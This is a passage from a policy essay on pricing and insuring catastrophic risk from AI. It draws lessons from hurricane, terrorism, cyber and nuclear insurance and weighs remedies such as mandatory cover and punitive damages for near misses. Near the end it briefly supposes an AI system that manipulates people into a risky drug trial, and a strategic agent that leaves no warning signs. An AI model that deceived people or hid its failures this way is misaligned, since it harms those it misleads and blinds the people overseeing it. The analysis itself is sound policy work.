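Insurers used to base hurricane rates largely on past storms. According to McClure, many states used 20 years of losses to set windstorm rates. A storm with a 2% yearly chance is absent from about two thirds of 20-year periods, and rates based on those periods include nothing for it. If one such storm falls within the period, the rate is set as if it were a 1-in-20-year event, which is two and a half times its actual frequency.

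Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992, after decades in which few strong hurricanes had hit the state. It cost insurers about $15 billion, and around ten of them failed. The earlier storms had also hit a coast with far fewer houses, so even a complete record of claims would have understated the loss. McClure's 20-year window shows a common practice, not what any failed insurer had charged, because McClure was writing 20 years before Andrew and about no state in particular. Andrew still fits the critics' argument well, because hurricanes were a familiar danger and insurers had plenty of claims from smaller hurricanes.

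Before September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism coverage in commercial policies at no extra charge, even though earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Trout puts the insured losses from the September 11 attacks at $32.5 billion, out of about $80 billion in total damage. A better rating formula would not have helped, because there was no terrorism premium to adjust. Insurers of AI agents are in much the same position when their coverage is silent.

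Prices then rose abruptly. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, so either the old price was far too low or the new one was far too high. Many insurers excluded terrorism. According to Trout and colleagues, banks had made insurance a condition of their loans, so major building projects stopped and airlines could not fly. Underpricing a disaster therefore also does harm afterwards, when insurers suddenly withdraw cover.

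Trout also argues that insurers had priced in attacks like NotPetya, the 2017 cyberattack that caused about $3 billion in insured losses, because American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. But the drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies, which the cyber loss ratio leaves out. The ratio may have been low largely because the losses fell on insurers who had not charged for them.

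### Nuclear liability as a counterexample

Nuclear liability insurance seems to contradict the argument. It pays people outside the plant for harm from an accident, and insurers have sold it profitably for more than 60 years with very few accidents to learn from. Utilities were unwilling to build reactors without affordable cover, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which capped their liability and required them to carry insurance. The pool that insurers formed to provide it, American Nuclear Insurers, now writes all such policies.

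In a draft of its 2021 report to Congress, the NRC says that the pool's underwriters rely mainly on judgement because they have so few losses. They consider a reactor's type, use, size, containment and location, giving the most weight to size and location. They also compare its operating history, including radioactive releases and breaches of regulations, with that of other reactors, and apply a credit or a charge. This resembles experience rating but uses incidents instead of claims. Trout cites evidence that the engineering ratings from the pool's inspections correlate with the NRC's reports and with a private safety index, so the ratings probably reflect real differences between plants.

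Claims affect the price through the Industry Credit Rating Plan. The pool puts about three quarters of each premium into a reserve that it can use only for claims and their expenses. Ten years later, it refunds part of that money, depending on the whole industry's claims.

| Year of premium | Share of the reserve refunded ten years later |
| --- | --- |
| 1976 | 37% |
| 1989 | 21% |
| 1999 | 82% |
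| 2008 | 92% |

By 2018 the pool had returned $782 million, about 47% of what policyholders paid from 1957 to 2008. The plan lets insurers charge a cautious price at first and refund much of it if the caution proves unnecessary. Until then, the money is available for a disaster. Reserve premiums from 2009 to 2017, which were not yet due for refund, came to about $640 million before claims, more than the $450 million limit on a policy. But each reactor owner's refund depends on everyone's claims, so the plan gives owners little reason to improve their own records.

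At these prices, the pool has always been able to pay. It spent about $522 million on claims and expenses up to 2018, compared with about $2.5 billion in premiums. Three Mile Island accounted for $71 million of that spending, roughly half the liability cover then available. However, no accident has used up a policy's limit, so this record cannot show whether the pool charged the right amount to cover one that would.

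Trout's best evidence that insurers were right about nuclear risk is a 1981 study of nuclear premiums. It inferred that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000. According to Trout, later events showed that the insurers were closer. He cites the NRC's *Changes in Probability of Core Damage Accidents* (1992), which estimated how likely each recorded mishap had been to end in core damage and added up these chances for each year.

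A premium is weak evidence of what an insurer believes, though. In 2019 the average site with one reactor paid $987,000 for $450 million of cover. If the whole premium went toward accidents that used up the limit, it would imply that insurers expected one every 456 years. But insurers had recently refunded 70% of an old premium, and keeping only 30% would imply one accident in about 1,500 years. Part of the premium also covers uncertainty and administrative costs. The insurers of the 1970s may have been closer to the truth because they were cautious, rather than because they estimated the risk well.

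The pool's members now keep more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers, which Trout also sees as a sign of growing confidence. Their share did rise, from 31% in 1998 to 66% in 2019, according to the NRC. But the number of insurers in the liability pool fell from 47 to 23 over the same period, so the confidence is that of the insurers who stayed. Several left after September 11, and one left after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, which cost the pool nothing.

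The pool has also covered only a small part of the possible harm. Its limit fell in real terms from $60 million in 1957, or $546 million in 2019 prices, to $450 million in 2019. In their risk assessments, plant owners estimate that the most extreme accidents would cost $6 billion to $57 billion outside the plant. Today's limit of $500 million would cover between 1% and 8% of that.

Nuclear liability is therefore good evidence that insurers can charge for a rare disaster when they have no competitors and set premiums without waiting for claims. It isn't evidence that experience rating can do so, and harm above the limit remains a separate problem.

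### Which remedies correct the price

Some remedies make a dangerous choice more expensive before anything goes wrong, while others mainly pay the victims.

| Remedy | Effect on the price beforehand | Money for victims afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe models | Can correct it, up to the policy limit | None by themselves |
| Mandatory cover | Extends it to the required limit | Up to the required limit |
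| Mutual owned by AI developers | Corrects it if members charge one another by risk | Up to what the members can pay |
| Catastrophe bonds | Adds an outside estimate of the risk | Secure, but limited and expensive |
| Equal payments by the whole industry | Little | Large, but slow |
| Government backstop | None, unless the government charges by risk | As much as the government promises |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Can include harm that no firm could pay for | None for victims of the disaster itself |

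Catastrophe models replace missing claims with simulated ones, but a model can be as wrong as a claims record. The 1-in-20,000 estimate for reactors came from such a model. Near misses can provide a check, as they did in the NRC's 1992 analysis. Suppose an insurer of 300 agents learns of 20 near misses in a year, and its engineers judge that each had a 1 in 200 chance of becoming a disaster. That implies 0.1 disasters in 300 agent-years, or one per 3,000 agent-years, even though no disaster has occurred. The estimate depends on the engineers' judgement and on deployers reporting their near misses.

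Mandatory cover makes a firm pay premiums for harm that it could not afford to compensate itself. If a law raised the payroll company's limit from $10 million to $100 million, its expected claims would rise by $45,000 a year, and letting the agent act alone would still be profitable. Ignoring the insurer's other charges, the limit would have to reach about $250 million before the premium cancelled the gain. The main objection is that insurers may not sell that much cover, in which case requiring it would amount to a ban.

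Trout would require developers of the most advanced models to insure against specific catastrophes. He would hold them liable without proof of fault, but cap the liability well above what they could pay themselves. He argues that a cap much above $200 billion would not make anyone more careful. He would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer it owns alone, since no outsider would then have money at stake. AIUC might gain from such a law, but Trout first argued for mandatory cover in 2024 as an independent researcher.

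AI developers could insure each other against catastrophes by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. They would understand each other's systems better than an ordinary insurer could, and they would have a reason to stop a careless member because they would pay for its failure. Nuclear reactor owners have a mutual that requires them to join the industry's safety institute. When managers at one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent those warnings to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two top executives lost their jobs.

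The nuclear industry can raise about $15 billion after an accident by charging each of 95 reactors about $158 million. The objection to copying this arrangement for AI is that there are too few developers. Five developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the same amount, and a disaster at one of them would probably damage the finances of the rest.

Catastrophe bonds draw on a larger pool of money. Investors put the money for claims in a trust in advance. They receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. In theory, the interest they demand also shows how large they think the risk is. Trout and colleagues object that investors know far less about advanced AI than its developers do, so somebody must still assess the risk before selling the bond. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

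The Price-Anderson Act covers nuclear accidents in several layers. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that, all reactor owners share the excess, which brings total cover to more than $16 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the limit on the owners' payments at $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting their full share would take almost seven years.

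Each owner owes the same share, however safe its reactor is. Dubin and Rothwell, in *Preparing for the Improbable*, conclude that basing payments on each reactor's risk would improve safety more than equal payments do. Equal payments still give owners some reason to watch one another, since any of them might have to pay for another's accident.

The act does not commit the government to paying for losses above these layers, although Trout and colleagues describe the government as the payer. Congress would have to decide whether to provide more money, and the act does not specify where that money would come from. The government once promised to cover large reactors, but that promise effectively ended as the industry's own payments grew. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that a cap on liability does not limit the harm.

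A true backstop would commit the government in advance. CSIS wants Congress to prepare one for AI losses that hit many firms at once, so that private insurers keep offering cover below it. A federal terrorism insurance programme brought insurers back this way after September 11. But Trout and colleagues call that programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it made policyholders less careful. A free backstop for AI would have the same fault, and it would lower premiums for risks that insurers already undercharge for. Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also questions why public money should stand behind private technology that does not clearly provide a public good. Charging developers for the backstop would partly answer both objections, but to set the charge the government would need to know the probability of such losses, which insurers don't know either.

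The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, so that companies pay before a disaster happens. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of an AI system that manipulates people into joining a risky drug trial. Some of them suffer side effects and sue. Their injuries are small enough for the company to pay for, but they are evidence that the system will deceive people and might have caused far greater harm. A court would therefore add punitive damages for the larger harm that the company risked.

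In the payroll example, suppose there are 1,000 near misses for every $500 million disaster. The company can then expect a near miss every two years, and an extra award of $490,000 for each one would make it pay the missing $245,000 a year on average. If there are only ten near misses per disaster, each extra award would have to be $49 million. The company has $30 million, so it would be judgment-proof again.

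Courts would also have to estimate how close each case came to disaster, and companies would have another reason to hide near misses. Insurers dislike punitive damages because these awards make liability harder to predict. Trout and colleagues report that scholars disagree about whether to expand or restrict punitive damages.

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes a more basic limit, which is that the method fails if a risk produces no warning before the catastrophe. A strategic agent could be such a risk, because it might leave no near misses to punish. If warnings turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval for AI systems, as is required for new drugs.
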